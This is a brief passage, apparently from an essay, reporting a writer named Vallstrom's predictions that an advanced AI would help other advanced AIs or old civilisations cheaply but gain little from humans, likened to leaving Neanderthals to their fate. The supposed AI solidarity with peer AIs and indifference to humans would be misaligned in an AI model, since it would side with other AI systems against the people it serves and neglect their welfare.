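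Vallstrom comes close to conceding the point in his predictions. He expects an advanced AI to help another advanced AI or an old civilisation that asks, if it gives up little by doing so. He thinks such beings would gain almost nothing from contacting humans, and adds that we probably wouldn't blame them for having left the Neanderthals to their fate.
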